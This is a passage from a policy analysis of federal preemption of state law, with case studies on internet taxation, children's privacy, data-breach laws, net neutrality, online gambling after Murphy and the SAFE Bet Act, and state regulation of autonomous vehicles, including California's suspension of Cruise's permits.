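The moratorium was narrower than many people supposed. A state could still tax a book bought online at the same rate as one bought in a shop. States had difficulty making out-of-state sellers collect the tax because of a separate Supreme Court rule, which the Court abandoned in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018). The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) notes that people often conflate the two issues. The same office's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption*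 (2021) found that courts had read the Act's preemption provisions narrowly. In 2019, for example, an Illinois appeals court upheld Chicago's 9% tax on streaming services. The city taxed some live performances and jukeboxes more lightly, but the court did not consider them similar enough to streaming for the tax to be discriminatory.

A grandfather clause let states that were already taxing internet access continue, originally to give them time to revise their tax codes. Thirteen states qualified, and by 2016 seven still did, including Texas and Ohio, as Mondaq's *President Obama Signs Legislation Making Internet Tax Freedom Act Permanent* reports. Congress ended the exemption on 30 June 2020, almost 22 years after it began.

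The moratorium itself lasted even longer. Congress had meant it to give a commission time to study how governments should tax online commerce. The commission reported in 2000 without the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations, and Congress extended the ban in 2001 anyway. The ban lapsed in November 2003, and Congress restored it retroactively a year later. It passed a seven-year extension in 2007 and two short ones in 2014. In 2015 it passed three more, one of them for only 11 days, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2015). Several of these extensions were clauses in large spending bills. Congress made the ban permanent in February 2016 as part of a trade bill, which the Senate approved 75 to 20, according to Taxgirl's *Congress Makes Internet Access Tax Ban Permanent* (2016).

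The expiry date, which is supposed to make legislators reconsider, mostly led them to renew the ban, because letting it end would have looked like permitting a new tax on every household's internet bill. The renewals don't prove that the policy was bad, since legislators may have liked it. *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) counts the Act as a possible example of wise deregulatory preemption. The Act covered a narrow and well-understood category of state law, and Congress had specifically decided that neither level of government should act there.

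The Act is a poorer guide to a moratorium on safety rules, such as the one proposed for AI. States that can't tax internet access can raise the money some other way, but they may have no substitute for regulating a hazard. The Act's history still suggests that anyone judging a temporary ban should consider what would happen if it never ended.

### Children's privacy: when is a state law "inconsistent"?

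The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires online services aimed at children under 13 to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information. The FTC and state attorneys general can enforce it, but parents can't sue under it. Its preemption clause bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent with" the Act's treatment of the same activities.

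That left open whether a state may forbid the same conduct as COPPA and let families sue. The question reached the courts after Google and its subsidiary YouTube paid $170 million in 2019 to settle claims by the FTC and New York that YouTube had collected children's data without parental consent. Children, acting through their parents, then sued under several states' laws, alleging that YouTube had tracked what they watched to target advertisements at them. Google argued that Congress had deliberately left enforcement to public officials, and a trial judge dismissed the case.

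The Ninth Circuit reinstated the families' lawsuit in December 2022 and reaffirmed that result in *Jones v. Google, LLC* (2023). It held that a state law forbidding what COPPA forbids is not inconsistent with COPPA, even if it adds a remedy. Google's alternative argument, conflict preemption, failed for the same reason, because deciding whether a state law is "inconsistent" with COPPA already means deciding whether the two conflict. The FTC (2023) supported the families after the court invited its opinion. Google agreed to settle for $30 million in August 2025.

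Under *Jones*, two sets of enforcers can apply the same children's privacy standard, but that standard has changed slowly. The FTC revised its COPPA rule in 2013 and did not finish another revision until 2025. The new version requires separate parental consent before a company discloses a child's data to third parties for purposes such as advertising. It also forbids keeping the data indefinitely and extends the definition of personal information to biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints. Companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of it.

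The FTC could not extend these protections to teenagers because the statute still covers only children under 13, but some states did. New York's Child Data Protection Act, which took effect in June 2025, restricts the use of data from anyone under 18. Since COPPA doesn't regulate data collection from teenagers, its preemption clause is a weak basis for challenging the New York law's protections for them. *Jones* did not settle how far a state may go beyond COPPA in protecting younger children, because the families in that case alleged only conduct that COPPA already prohibited.

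### Data breaches: what happened without preemption

California passed the first state breach-notification law in 2002. From July 2003, a business had to tell Californians if an unauthorised person acquired their unencrypted personal data. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that it had sold their records to criminals posing as legitimate customers. Officials in other states asked why their residents had heard nothing, and ChoicePoint notified roughly 110,000 more people. Other legislatures soon copied California, and in 2018 Alabama became the fiftieth state with such a law.

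Members of Congress repeatedly proposed a national law but could not agree on how strict it should be or whether it should override stronger state laws. Federal rules cover particular industries, such as health care, but no general federal law has replaced the state ones. State laws differ on what counts as personal data, how quickly companies must send notices and whether they must tell a regulator. Handling these differences adds expense for companies that may already be dealing with a theft.

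Some states adopted breach disclosure laws years before others, which gave researchers a comparison group that a national rule would have removed. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) studied identity-theft reports that consumers made to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. They compared changes in reports from states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet done so, accounting for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

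The estimate was not stable. In the version that Romanosky and colleagues presented in 2008, with data only to 2007, the reduction was about 2%, and they could not distinguish it from zero. Consumer reports are also an imperfect measure, because many victims never contact the FTC, and publicity about breaches may prompt more of them to report. Spillovers could hide some of the benefit, because once ChoicePoint had notified people nationwide, states without a law were no longer a clean comparison group.

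Breach notices can have only a limited effect on identity theft. By the 2011 paper's figures, corporate breaches caused at most 35% of known cases, and a notice helps only if the recipient acts on it or the prospect of sending it makes the company more careful. A later study described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* separated the laws by features such as who must receive notice and who can sue, since an overall average may hide the ones that work. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still considered the question far from settled. The state laws may well have produced a modest benefit, and they certainly gave people information that no general federal law required companies to provide. Most Americans had a right to that information more than a decade before Alabama acted.

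### Broadband: can an agency preempt after giving up its power?

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat lawful traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some websites or charging others for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted binding net neutrality rules in 2015. To do so, it classified broadband as a telecommunications service, which Congress has given it broad powers to regulate.

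In December 2017, under new leadership, the FCC voted to reclassify broadband as a lightly regulated "information service" and repeal most of the net neutrality rules. It also tried to stop states from replacing them. Inside Global Tech's *Federal Appellate Court Largely Upholds FCC's Order Repealing Most Net Neutrality Rules* (2019) reports that the FCC's "Preemption Directive" would have barred states from imposing any requirement that the FCC had "repealed or decided to refrain from imposing", or anything "more stringent" than its new order.

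In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the repeal but struck down the directive. An agency can preempt state law only with power that Congress has given it. The FCC's power to impose net-neutrality rules had come from classifying broadband as a telecommunications service, which it had just stopped doing. The FCC cited a general federal policy of leaving the internet unregulated, but the court held that a policy statement does not confer authority. The digital-rights group EFF mocked the FCC for disclaiming authority over internet providers while still claiming the power to stop states from regulating them.

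The FCC's position had some support. Judge Stephen Williams, dissenting on this point, reasoned that the power to choose deregulation should include the power to keep states from undoing it. The Federalist Society's *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services* cites Eighth Circuit decisions from 2007 and 2018 holding that state regulation of an information service conflicted with the federal policy of nonregulation. When the Supreme Court declined to review the 2018 decision in October 2019, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that he doubted such a policy could preempt state law. He later expressed a similar doubt about agency action in general in his *Durnell* opinion.

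*Mozilla* left the validity of individual state laws to later cases, in which judges would decide whether a particular law conflicted with a federal one. California's 2018 law was the main test. It restored the ban on blocking, slowing and paid priority, and also stopped providers from taking payment to exempt certain services from customers' data limits. A federal judge refused to block the law in February 2021, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022). In March 2021, before the appeal was decided, AT&T ended its paid-exemption programme across the country, explaining that internet traffic does not follow state borders. Supporters of state regulation hope that one state's law will change a national product in this way, while critics object that Californians' representatives end up governing everyone else.

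New York went further with a 2021 law that required providers to offer low-income households broadband for about $15 a month. The FCC had expressly declined to impose this kind of price regulation even in 2015. The Second Circuit upheld the law in April 2024, for reasons similar to those in *Mozilla*. When the law took effect in January 2025, AT&T stopped selling its wireless home-internet service in the state. An agency that gives up its authority may therefore expose companies to stricter state rules than the ones it repealed.

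In 2024 the FCC tried to reclaim its authority by again classifying broadband as a telecommunications service. The Sixth Circuit struck down that order on 2 January 2025. The Supreme Court had recently ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so the judges interpreted the communications statute themselves and concluded that broadband is an information service. The decision was a victory for internet providers, but it weakened any future attempt by the FCC to override the states because, by *Mozilla*'s logic, an agency that can't regulate broadband in this way can't forbid states to do it either. In August 2025 the advocacy groups that had defended the order decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court.

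It is hard to say how much consumers lost when the federal rules ended. Opponents of the repeal often cite firefighters in Santa Clara County, California, whose connection Verizon severely slowed during a 2018 wildfire because they had exceeded their plan's data allowance. The 2015 rules may not have prohibited that. Providers did not start blocking websites widely after the repeal, but state laws, public scrutiny and the possibility of new federal rules may all have discouraged them. California's ban remains enforceable, while customers in states without such a law depend mainly on their provider's promises and on general consumer-protection law.

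## A federal ban imposed through the states: online gambling

The FCC could not override state broadband laws because Congress had not given it the power. Congress itself passed the ban on sports betting, the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act of 1992 (PASPA), but lost in court because the ban was directed at state legislatures rather than the people taking bets. Two other federal laws, the Wire Act of 1961 and the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 (UIGEA), apply directly to gambling businesses and remain in force.

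### The Wire Act

The Wire Act came out of Attorney General Robert F. Kennedy's campaign against organised crime, as Gibson Dunn (2021) recounts. A betting business commits a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, if it uses "a wire communication facility" to send bets, or information that helps people place them, across state or national borders. The words "on any sporting event or contest" appear only once, partway through a long sentence, and for 40 years hardly anyone needed to know whether they limited the whole prohibition.

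Online lotteries made the question urgent, and the Justice Department's answer changed, as the First Circuit recounts in *NH Lottery Commission v. Rosen*. In 2005 the department warned Illinois that selling lottery tickets online would be a crime, even to people inside Illinois, if the data passed through another state. After New York and Illinois asked again in 2009, the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded in 2011 that the Act covers only sports betting. States began selling lottery tickets online, and in 2013 Nevada, Delaware and New Jersey opened regulated poker or casino sites.

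The same office reversed itself in November 2018, concluding that all but one of the Act's prohibitions cover every kind of bet. It acknowledged that states had relied on the earlier opinion but did not think this was reason enough to keep it. New Hampshire's lottery sued. It had put $87.2 million into the state's education fund in fiscal 2018, and even the tickets it sold in shops depended on backup servers outside the state. In January 2021 the First Circuit held that the Act covers only sports betting, and the department did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

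Congress did not change the disputed wording in those years. States built businesses that were lawful under one federal interpretation and then faced prosecution under another. States run this risk whenever their authority depends on how an agency interprets an old statute.

### Payment blocking and the offshore poker sites

UIGEA mostly relies on other laws to define which online bets are illegal. A bet is unlawful under the Act if it breaks a federal or state law where the customer makes it or the business receives it. The Act excludes bets made within a single state that has authorised them, even if the data crosses a state line on the way. For this exclusion to apply, the state must require data security and checks on customers' age and location. States that later legalised online gambling built on these few federal minimum requirements.

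The Act works by interrupting payments. A gambling business may not accept a card payment, transfer or cheque for an unlawful online bet. Regulations that banks had to follow from June 2010 require payment systems to have procedures for blocking such transactions. Suppose a poker player in Texas tries to deposit $100 with an offshore site. If the site identifies itself honestly, the payment carries a gambling code and the player's bank can decline it. To keep American customers, the site has to disguise what the payment is for.

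PartyGaming, a large poker company listed on the London Stock Exchange, left the American market in October 2006, as soon as UIGEA became law. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, which were privately owned, stayed and picked up many of its customers. On 15 April 2011 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against 11 people connected with those two sites and a third, Absolute Poker. The prosecutors alleged that the sites had deceived banks by disguising deposits as purchases of goods such as golf balls and jewellery from fake online shops. The charges included bank fraud and money laundering as well as UIGEA offences.

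PokerStars had kept its customers' money separate and began refunding American players within weeks. Full Tilt couldn't do the same. That September, prosecutors alleged that it owed players around the world about $390 million, including $150 million to Americans, and had only about $60 million in the bank. Its owners had paid themselves more than $440 million. Payment blocking had also contributed to the gap, because when Full Tilt ran short of processors willing to collect deposits, it still credited players' accounts with about $130 million that it never received.

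American players waited until 2014 for their first repayments, which were paid from money PokerStars had forfeited in a settlement. Full Tilt's owners were responsible for the missing funds, and PokerStars' conduct under the same law shows that UIGEA did not make the loss inevitable. But the Act drove out a publicly traded company and left Americans' deposits with businesses that no American regulator supervised. New Jersey, by contrast, requires its licensed sites to hold customers' money in a separate bank account.

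### PASPA and New Jersey's change of heart

PASPA made it unlawful for a state to "sponsor, operate, advertise, promote, license, or authorize" betting on sports. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) explains, the Attorney General and the sports leagues could sue to stop a state from legalising sports betting, or a business from operating under a state's permission, but the act did not make sports betting a federal crime. Nevada kept its casino sportsbooks, and three other states kept sports lotteries or pools. New Jersey had a year to legalise sports betting in Atlantic City but did not do so.

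States handled enforcement under their own criminal laws, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that PASPA would cost the federal government nothing. The Act contained no federal rules about fair odds, customers' money or addiction. Its supporters argued that it would protect young people and the integrity of sport by keeping existing state bans in place.

By 2011 Atlantic City's casinos were losing business to neighbouring states, and New Jersey's voters approved sports betting. The sports leagues sued and won, although the Third Circuit commented that repealing a ban was not the same as authorising the banned activity. New Jersey acted on this distinction in 2014 by repealing its ban on sports betting at casinos and racetracks for people aged 21 and over. The leagues sued and won again, and the Supreme Court took the case.

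### Why the Court struck PASPA down

Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion can be set out in four steps.

1. The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, and the power to issue orders to state governments isn't on it. The Court had already applied this rule in *New York v. United States* (1992), to a law that made states either take ownership of radioactive waste or regulate it as Congress instructed. It applied the rule again in *Printz v. United States* (1997), to a law that made local police run background checks on gun buyers.

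2. A state "authorizes" sports betting when it repeals a ban, because people then have a right to do what the law used to forbid. PASPA therefore stopped New Jersey from repealing its own statute.

3. An order not to pass a law is still an order. The leagues argued that *New York* and *Printz* concerned only commands to act. Alito imagined Congress ordering states with legal betting to outlaw it and the other states to keep their bans, and saw no reason why the first order would intrude more than the second.

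4. PASPA's ban on authorisation was therefore unconstitutional unless it was a valid preemption provision.

Alito set a two-part test for valid preemption. First, the federal provision must use a power that the Constitution gives Congress. The Supremacy Clause doesn't supply one, because it only settles which law prevails in a conflict. Second, the provision must be "best read as one that regulates private actors", either by restricting what they do or by giving them rights. PASPA's ban on state authorisation did neither, so the ban would not have applied to someone who opened a betting shop without state permission.

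Seven justices agreed on this point. Six also struck down the rest of PASPA, including the part that applied to private operators, which the other three would have kept. That part covered only betting that a state had allowed, so on its own it would have made sports betting a federal violation just in the states that chose to allow it.

The decision left Congress free to ban sports betting directly, but the federal government would have to enforce the ban itself. Alito considered this a merit of the rule, because voters can tell whom to blame for a federal ban and Congress has to weigh the benefits of a programme against what it costs to run.

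### Can Congress simply order states not to regulate?

Suppose Congress barred states for ten years from regulating the new machine in the accident-reporting example, and did nothing else. Fu and Phillips-Robins read *Murphy* as forbidding this, because Congress would have created no federal scheme to regulate private actors. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* similarly describes the decision as slightly narrowing Congress's power to preempt.

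The counter-argument comes from *Murphy* itself. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 provides that no state may "enact or enforce" a law relating to airlines' rates, routes or services, which looks like an order to the states. Alito wrote that it would be "a mistake to be confused" by the phrasing, because in substance the clause gives airlines a federal right to do business subject only to certain federal constraints. A defender of the ten-year ban would say that it likewise gives the machine's operators a right to be free of state rules.

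That defence is stronger than it would have been for PASPA. PASPA stopped states from allowing sports betting, so it gave betting businesses no new freedom, whereas a ban on state regulation does free private companies. *Murphy* also describes preemption as a federal law that "imposes restrictions or confers rights", and the "or" suggests that conferring a right may be enough. The Internet Tax Freedom Act is also worded as a command to the states, but it can be read as giving customers a right not to pay certain taxes.

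It is uncertain whether the Court would accept a federal right that came with no federal constraints. Airlines stayed under federal safety regulation after 1978, whereas the operators of the machine would have no regulator. A challenger could fairly argue that a law that only prohibits state action is best read as regulating states. Congress could reduce the risk by expressly giving the operators a federal right, and reduce it further by adding federal duties. *Murphy* is therefore a serious obstacle to a carelessly drafted moratorium, but a much smaller one if Congress is willing to regulate the companies itself.

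### What the states did next

Six states legalised sports betting within a year of *Murphy*. By early 2025, 38 states had legalised it and 30 of them allowed betting by phone, according to *The SAFE Bet Act* (Office of Rep. Paul Tonko, 2025). Americans legally bet $147.91 billion on sports in 2024, more than 95% of it online. No federal standard replaced PASPA, so each state wrote its own safeguards.

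Online operators must verify each customer's identity and location. Most states set the minimum age at 21, but New Hampshire, Wyoming and Kentucky chose 18 when they legalised. States generally keep a self-exclusion list, which people can join to have operators refuse their bets for a set period, such as one or five years. The lists usually apply only within the state, so a gambler who signs up in New Jersey is not protected by that list in Philadelphia unless the operator chooses to apply it there.

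Advertising rules differ more from state to state. Massachusetts restricts advertisements where at least a quarter of the audience is likely to be under 21. Ohio prohibits operators from calling a bet "risk-free" if customers can lose their own money, and in 2023 it fined DraftKings, one of the two largest operators, $350,000 for mailing advertisements to about 2,500 people under 21. Four states, including Ohio and Maryland, stopped operators in 2024 from offering bets on how individual college athletes perform.

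Limits on spending are the weakest part of most state systems. States commonly require operators to let customers set limits on deposits, losses or time, but few impose limits on customers who haven't set their own. In New Jersey, a customer whose lifetime deposits pass $2,500 must acknowledge this to continue betting. Massachusetts and Iowa ban credit card deposits, but many other states allow them.

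A reporter for the news organisation ProPublica tested these protections by betting like a problem gambler, and DraftKings gave the reporter VIP status. In response, Ohio's regulators proposed limits on when apps may send advertisements to customers who have turned on responsible-gambling tools, and Louisiana began looking into how operators entice people to bet (Pearson, 2026, *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings*). Pennsylvania legislators had already proposed new online safeguards in June (Dawson, 2026, *Pennsylvania lawmakers propose bipartisan bills to rein in online gambling*).

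States can respond to a newly discovered harm, but they do so one at a time, so a gambler's protection depends on where they live. Even powerful organisations find this cumbersome. When five professional leagues and their players' unions wanted lifetime bans for bettors who threaten athletes, they had to ask the regulators of 35 states (Tupikova 2026, *Five US Leagues Ask 35 States to Ban Bettors Who Threaten Athletes*).

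### Effects on household finances

States legalised betting at different times, so economists could compare states in the same way as the research on data breach laws did. *Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) used the bank and card transactions of more than 230,000 households to estimate the effects of legal online betting.

Betting rose quickly after legalisation and kept rising. Households paid for it by saving less rather than by cutting back on other gambling or entertainment. Net investment, such as transfers to brokerage accounts, fell by nearly 14%, or roughly $2 for every dollar bet. Among households already short of money, credit-card debt grew and overdrafts became more common.

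Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio (2024) applied a similar design to the credit records of roughly 7 million people in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*. Average credit scores fell by about 0.3% in states that legalised. The effects were considerably larger in states with online betting than in those with only in-person betting. In the online states, bankruptcies rose by 25 to 30% and the amount of debt in collections rose by about 8%. The damage built up over several years.

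The direction of these findings is believable, since two different kinds of financial record agree and the harm is greatest where betting is easiest. The size of the bankruptcy estimate is harder to accept. If one household in ten bets online, a 25% rise in all bankruptcies would mean that the rate among bettors had more than tripled. That isn't impossible, since heavy losses are concentrated among a few gamblers. But many states legalised online betting around the time of the pandemic, when relief payments and pauses on debt collection were distorting bankruptcy figures, perhaps more in some states than in others.

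Neither dataset captures cash bets with illegal bookmakers well. Before *Murphy*, the American Gaming Association, the casino industry's trade group, estimated that Americans illegally bet about $150 billion a year on sports. Household finances deteriorated, which suggests that phone betting created many new bettors or made existing ones bet more. If legal apps had merely taken over the illegal business, household finances should have changed little.

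PASPA therefore probably prevented some financial harm, even though it contained no consumer protections. The studies don't show which safeguards would prevent the same harm in a legal market, because they compare legal betting with none, and online betting with in-person betting, but not states that have strict rules with states that have lax ones.

### The argument over a federal floor

Senators Orrin Hatch and Chuck Schumer proposed federal standards within months of *Murphy*, but their bill did not advance. The main proposal since then is the U.S. Senate's *SAFE Bet Act* (2025), which Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in March alongside Representative Paul Tonko's House version. It avoids PASPA's mistake by regulating private actors. It would prohibit any person from accepting a sports bet, then exempt licensed operators in states whose betting programmes the Attorney General has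 approved. A state that didn't want to take part would not have to do anything, and the federal ban would apply there.

To win approval for three years at a time, a state would have to set a minimum age of 21 and honour a national self-exclusion list. Operators could take no more than five deposits from a customer in 24 hours, and none by credit card. Before accepting bets of more than $1,000 in a day or $10,000 in 30 days, they would have to check that the customer could afford them, for example by verifying that the deposit was no more than 30% of monthly income. The bill would also ban VIP schemes, bets placed after a game has started, advertisements between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., and the use of AI to track a person's bets or target offers at them. States could add stricter rules, because the bill expressly disclaims preemption.

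Supporters argue that state-by-state protection fails the people who most need it. Tonko (2026), in *I'm Fighting to Hold Betting Companies Accountable*, describes Ray Mikesell, a young man from Pittsburgh who lost his savings and his home to betting apps and died by suicide at 24. A month later, his parents found that his phone was still receiving promotional offers. Tonko overstates the case in calling the market "largely unregulated". Pennsylvania licenses operators and runs a self-exclusion list, though the list helps only people who sign up for it.

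States also have a financial reason to regulate operators lightly. New York taxes online sportsbooks' revenue at 51%, which brings in roughly $1 billion a year, and a strict deposit limit would reduce that income. The federal government has less money at stake, and a national minimum standard would stop operators from playing one state off against another.

The American Gaming Association called the original 2024 version of the bill a "slap in the face to state legislatures and gaming regulators", Gaming Intelligence reported. In September 2026 the association still held that state regulators oversee gambling best and already protect consumers enough, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *美民主黨議員促賭博改革 防沉迷、護消費權益*). The industry also warns that tight limits would send gamblers back to illegal sites. The experience of Full Tilt's customers shows the risk of using such sites, although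 a bettor who faces an affordability check at a licensed app has more lawful choices than a poker player had in 2010.

The objection about expertise is a good one, though it counts for less against a floor than against a ceiling, because under a floor the state gaming commissions would go on regulating. Those commissions have years of experience, and Congress would be giving the power of approval to the Justice Department, which reversed its own reading of the Wire Act within a decade. No federal agency has the job or the money to lead research on gambling addiction, as Ripon Advance's *Moore introduces bipartisan bill to study gambling addiction* (2026) points out. The bill it describes would pay for a study out of the federal tax on legal bets.

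Congress has not passed the SAFE Bet Act, and a trade analysis in June, Tribal Gaming's *What the SAFE Bet Act would mean for tribal sports betting* (2026), judged that it was unlikely to pass soon. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In October Blumenthal widened his inquiry into VIP schemes to several more companies, according to SBC Americas' *Blumenthal steps up VIP probe by quizzing leading sportsbooks, prediction markets* (2026). These include prediction markets, which offer sports contracts on federal exchanges.

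## Preemption that waits for a federal standard: autonomous vehicles

The federal statute on car safety regulates manufacturers directly, so it avoids the defect that made PASPA unconstitutional. It also leaves a state's rule in force until a federal safety standard covers the same subject. No federal standard yet covers how well a computer drives, so states have been able to write their own rules for autonomous vehicles, which drive themselves for all or part of a trip. Since 2017, members of Congress have been trying to limit those rules.

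### How the Vehicle Safety Act works

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires the Department of Transportation to set minimum performance standards for new vehicles. The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes them. Each standard must use objective terms so that a manufacturer can test whether a car complies. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. The agency can order a recall for a dangerous defect even where no standard applies.

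Under the Act's preemption clause, "when a motor vehicle safety standard is in effect", a state may have its own standard for "the same aspect of performance" only if it is identical to the federal one. For example, a federal standard sets the distance in which a car must be able to stop, so no state can require a shorter one. If NHTSA had never written that standard, each state could have chosen its own distance. Federal preemption therefore expands one standard at a time, and Congress could use the same design for AI.

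The Supreme Court took the words "in effect" literally in *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995). Two people sued truck manufacturers after crashes with trucks that had no antilock brakes. An appeals court had struck down the relevant part of the federal braking standard in 1978, and NHTSA had not replaced it. The manufacturers argued that the suits conflicted with federal law anyway. The Court unanimously disagreed, because there was no federal standard for the suits to conflict with.

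The Act's savings clause provides that complying with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court nevertheless held that federal law preempted the suit, for a reason specific to the airbag rule.

Alexis Geier was hurt in 1992 when her 1987 Honda Accord, which had no airbag, hit a tree. The federal standard required manufacturers to put airbags or other automatic restraints in only 10% of their 1987 cars. Five justices found that the Department of Transportation had wanted a gradual phase-in and a mix of devices, partly because it feared a public backlash against airbags. A verdict that every car should have had an airbag would have defeated that plan.

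In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the standard also let manufacturers choose, this time between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt in certain rear seats. Thanh Williamson died in a Mazda minivan while wearing a lap belt, and her family sued. The Court unanimously let the suit proceed. The department had permitted lap belts mainly because it thought shoulder belts in those seats would cost too much for the benefit, and it had no wish to preserve variety. A manufacturer that follows a federal standard can therefore still lose in court unless regulators had a reason to keep the choice open.

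### When the car is also the driver

The federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles, while the states have regulated drivers through licensing, traffic laws, registration and insurance. State highway officials want to keep this division for autonomous vehicles, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*.

Driving software doesn't fit this division. A state might call a rule about yielding to fire engines a traffic law, while a manufacturer might call it a performance standard for its braking software. Under the 1966 Act, the two sides have had little reason to settle the question, because without a federal standard on the subject the state's rule survives either way. Under the bills of 2017, the rule's survival would have depended on the answer.

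### The SELF DRIVE and AV START Acts

The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House of Representatives passed by voice vote in September 2017, would have barred states from regulating the "design, construction, or performance" of highly automated vehicles unless their rule was identical to a federal standard. Unlike existing law, the bill would have applied this bar even where no federal standard was in effect. States would have lost their performance rules at once, while NHTSA might have taken years to write federal ones.

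In the meantime, companies would have sent NHTSA safety assessments describing how they had dealt with risks, but the agency could not have made a company wait while it reviewed them. The bill preserved common-law suits. It also preserved state powers over matters such as licensing, registration and traffic, as long as states did not use them to unreasonably restrict a vehicle's design or performance.

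A manufacturer that wants to sell a car without a steering wheel or brake pedal may need an exemption from standards written for human drivers, and NHTSA can exempt only 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer a year. The House bill would also have raised that limit to 25,000 in the first year and 100,000 by the third.

The Senate's AV START Act, which a committee approved in October 2017, was somewhat more cautious. Its limits rose from 15,000 to 80,000, and it overrode state performance rules only on the nine subjects that a company's safety report had to cover. But it also gave regulators no power to delay a car while they reviewed the report.

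AV START never reached a vote of the full Senate. Its sponsors needed nearly every senator's consent to bring it up quickly, but in March 2018 five Democratic senators wrote that the technology was not ready and the bill's protections were too weak. They also objected that companies could use contract terms to force injured passengers into private arbitration. Days later, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An attempt to add the bill to a spending package failed that December, and AV START and its House counterpart both lapsed in January 2019.

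### Permits, guidance and crash reports

California had required permits for testing self-driving cars since 2014. When Uber put its cars on San Francisco's streets without one in December 2016, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked their registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed the company. Fifteen months later, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot regulate, mainly blamed the safety driver, who had been watching a video. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's lack of oversight.

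California extended its system to cars without a safety driver in 2018. Companies now need DMV permits to test and deploy them, and a separate permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. In 2017, Texas instead chose to require no permit and barred its cities from regulating the cars. It added a state authorisation requirement in 2025.

The federal government mostly issued guidance. NHTSA invited companies to publish safety self-assessments, but the NTSB noted in 2019 that only 16 of more than 80 companies had done so. The Department of Transportation released its latest national strategy on 3 September 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the strategy replaces policy statements going back to 2016 and, like them, creates no binding obligations.

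NHTSA's Standing General Order of June 2021 requires manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems, as well as some involving driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. Companies at first had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA amended the order in August 2021 and 2023, and a third amendment in 2025 extended that deadline to five days and cut reporting of minor incidents. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes the 2025 changes as modest. Because the order requires companies to report information and sets no performance standard, it does not trigger the preemption clause, and California can require its own crash reports.

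### Cruise loses its permits

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the light, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

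Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop and nobody from the company mentioned the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to show the full video, but a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. Employees knew about the dragging and chose to "let the video speak for itself".

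The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after California's order, although the order did not apply to the company's cars in Texas, Arizona and Florida. In November it recalled 950 cars to change the software, and its chief executive resigned. Federal penalties did not come until September 2024, when Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its early reports under the Standing General Order had left out the dragging. That November, it admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi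 business in December.

California took 22 days to stop Cruise's cars, while NHTSA took almost a year to penalise the company. NHTSA could investigate Cruise and seek a recall, but it had not issued a permit that it could suspend. If the 2017 House bill had become law, Cruise could have argued that California's permit conditions were performance rules and therefore void. California would have replied that they were a form of licensing. A court would have had to settle that dispute while the DMV was deciding whether to suspend Cruise's permits.

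### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Representative Bob Latta introduced a new SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026 (Bill Sponsor, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). A manufacturer would need a "safety case" before selling an automated vehicle, meaning a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle does not present an unreasonable risk. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to turn this requirement into a formal standard, and could ask to see any safety case. As in the 2017 bill, the manufacturer would not need approval.

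The new preemption clause is narrower than the one in the 2017 bill, but it would still apply without a federal standard. Once a manufacturer has developed a safety case, no state could prohibit the manufacturer "in whole or in part" from selling the vehicle or introducing it into interstate commerce. States would keep their traffic laws, vehicle registration, inspections, insurance rules and general consumer-protection laws. Common-law suits would still be allowed.

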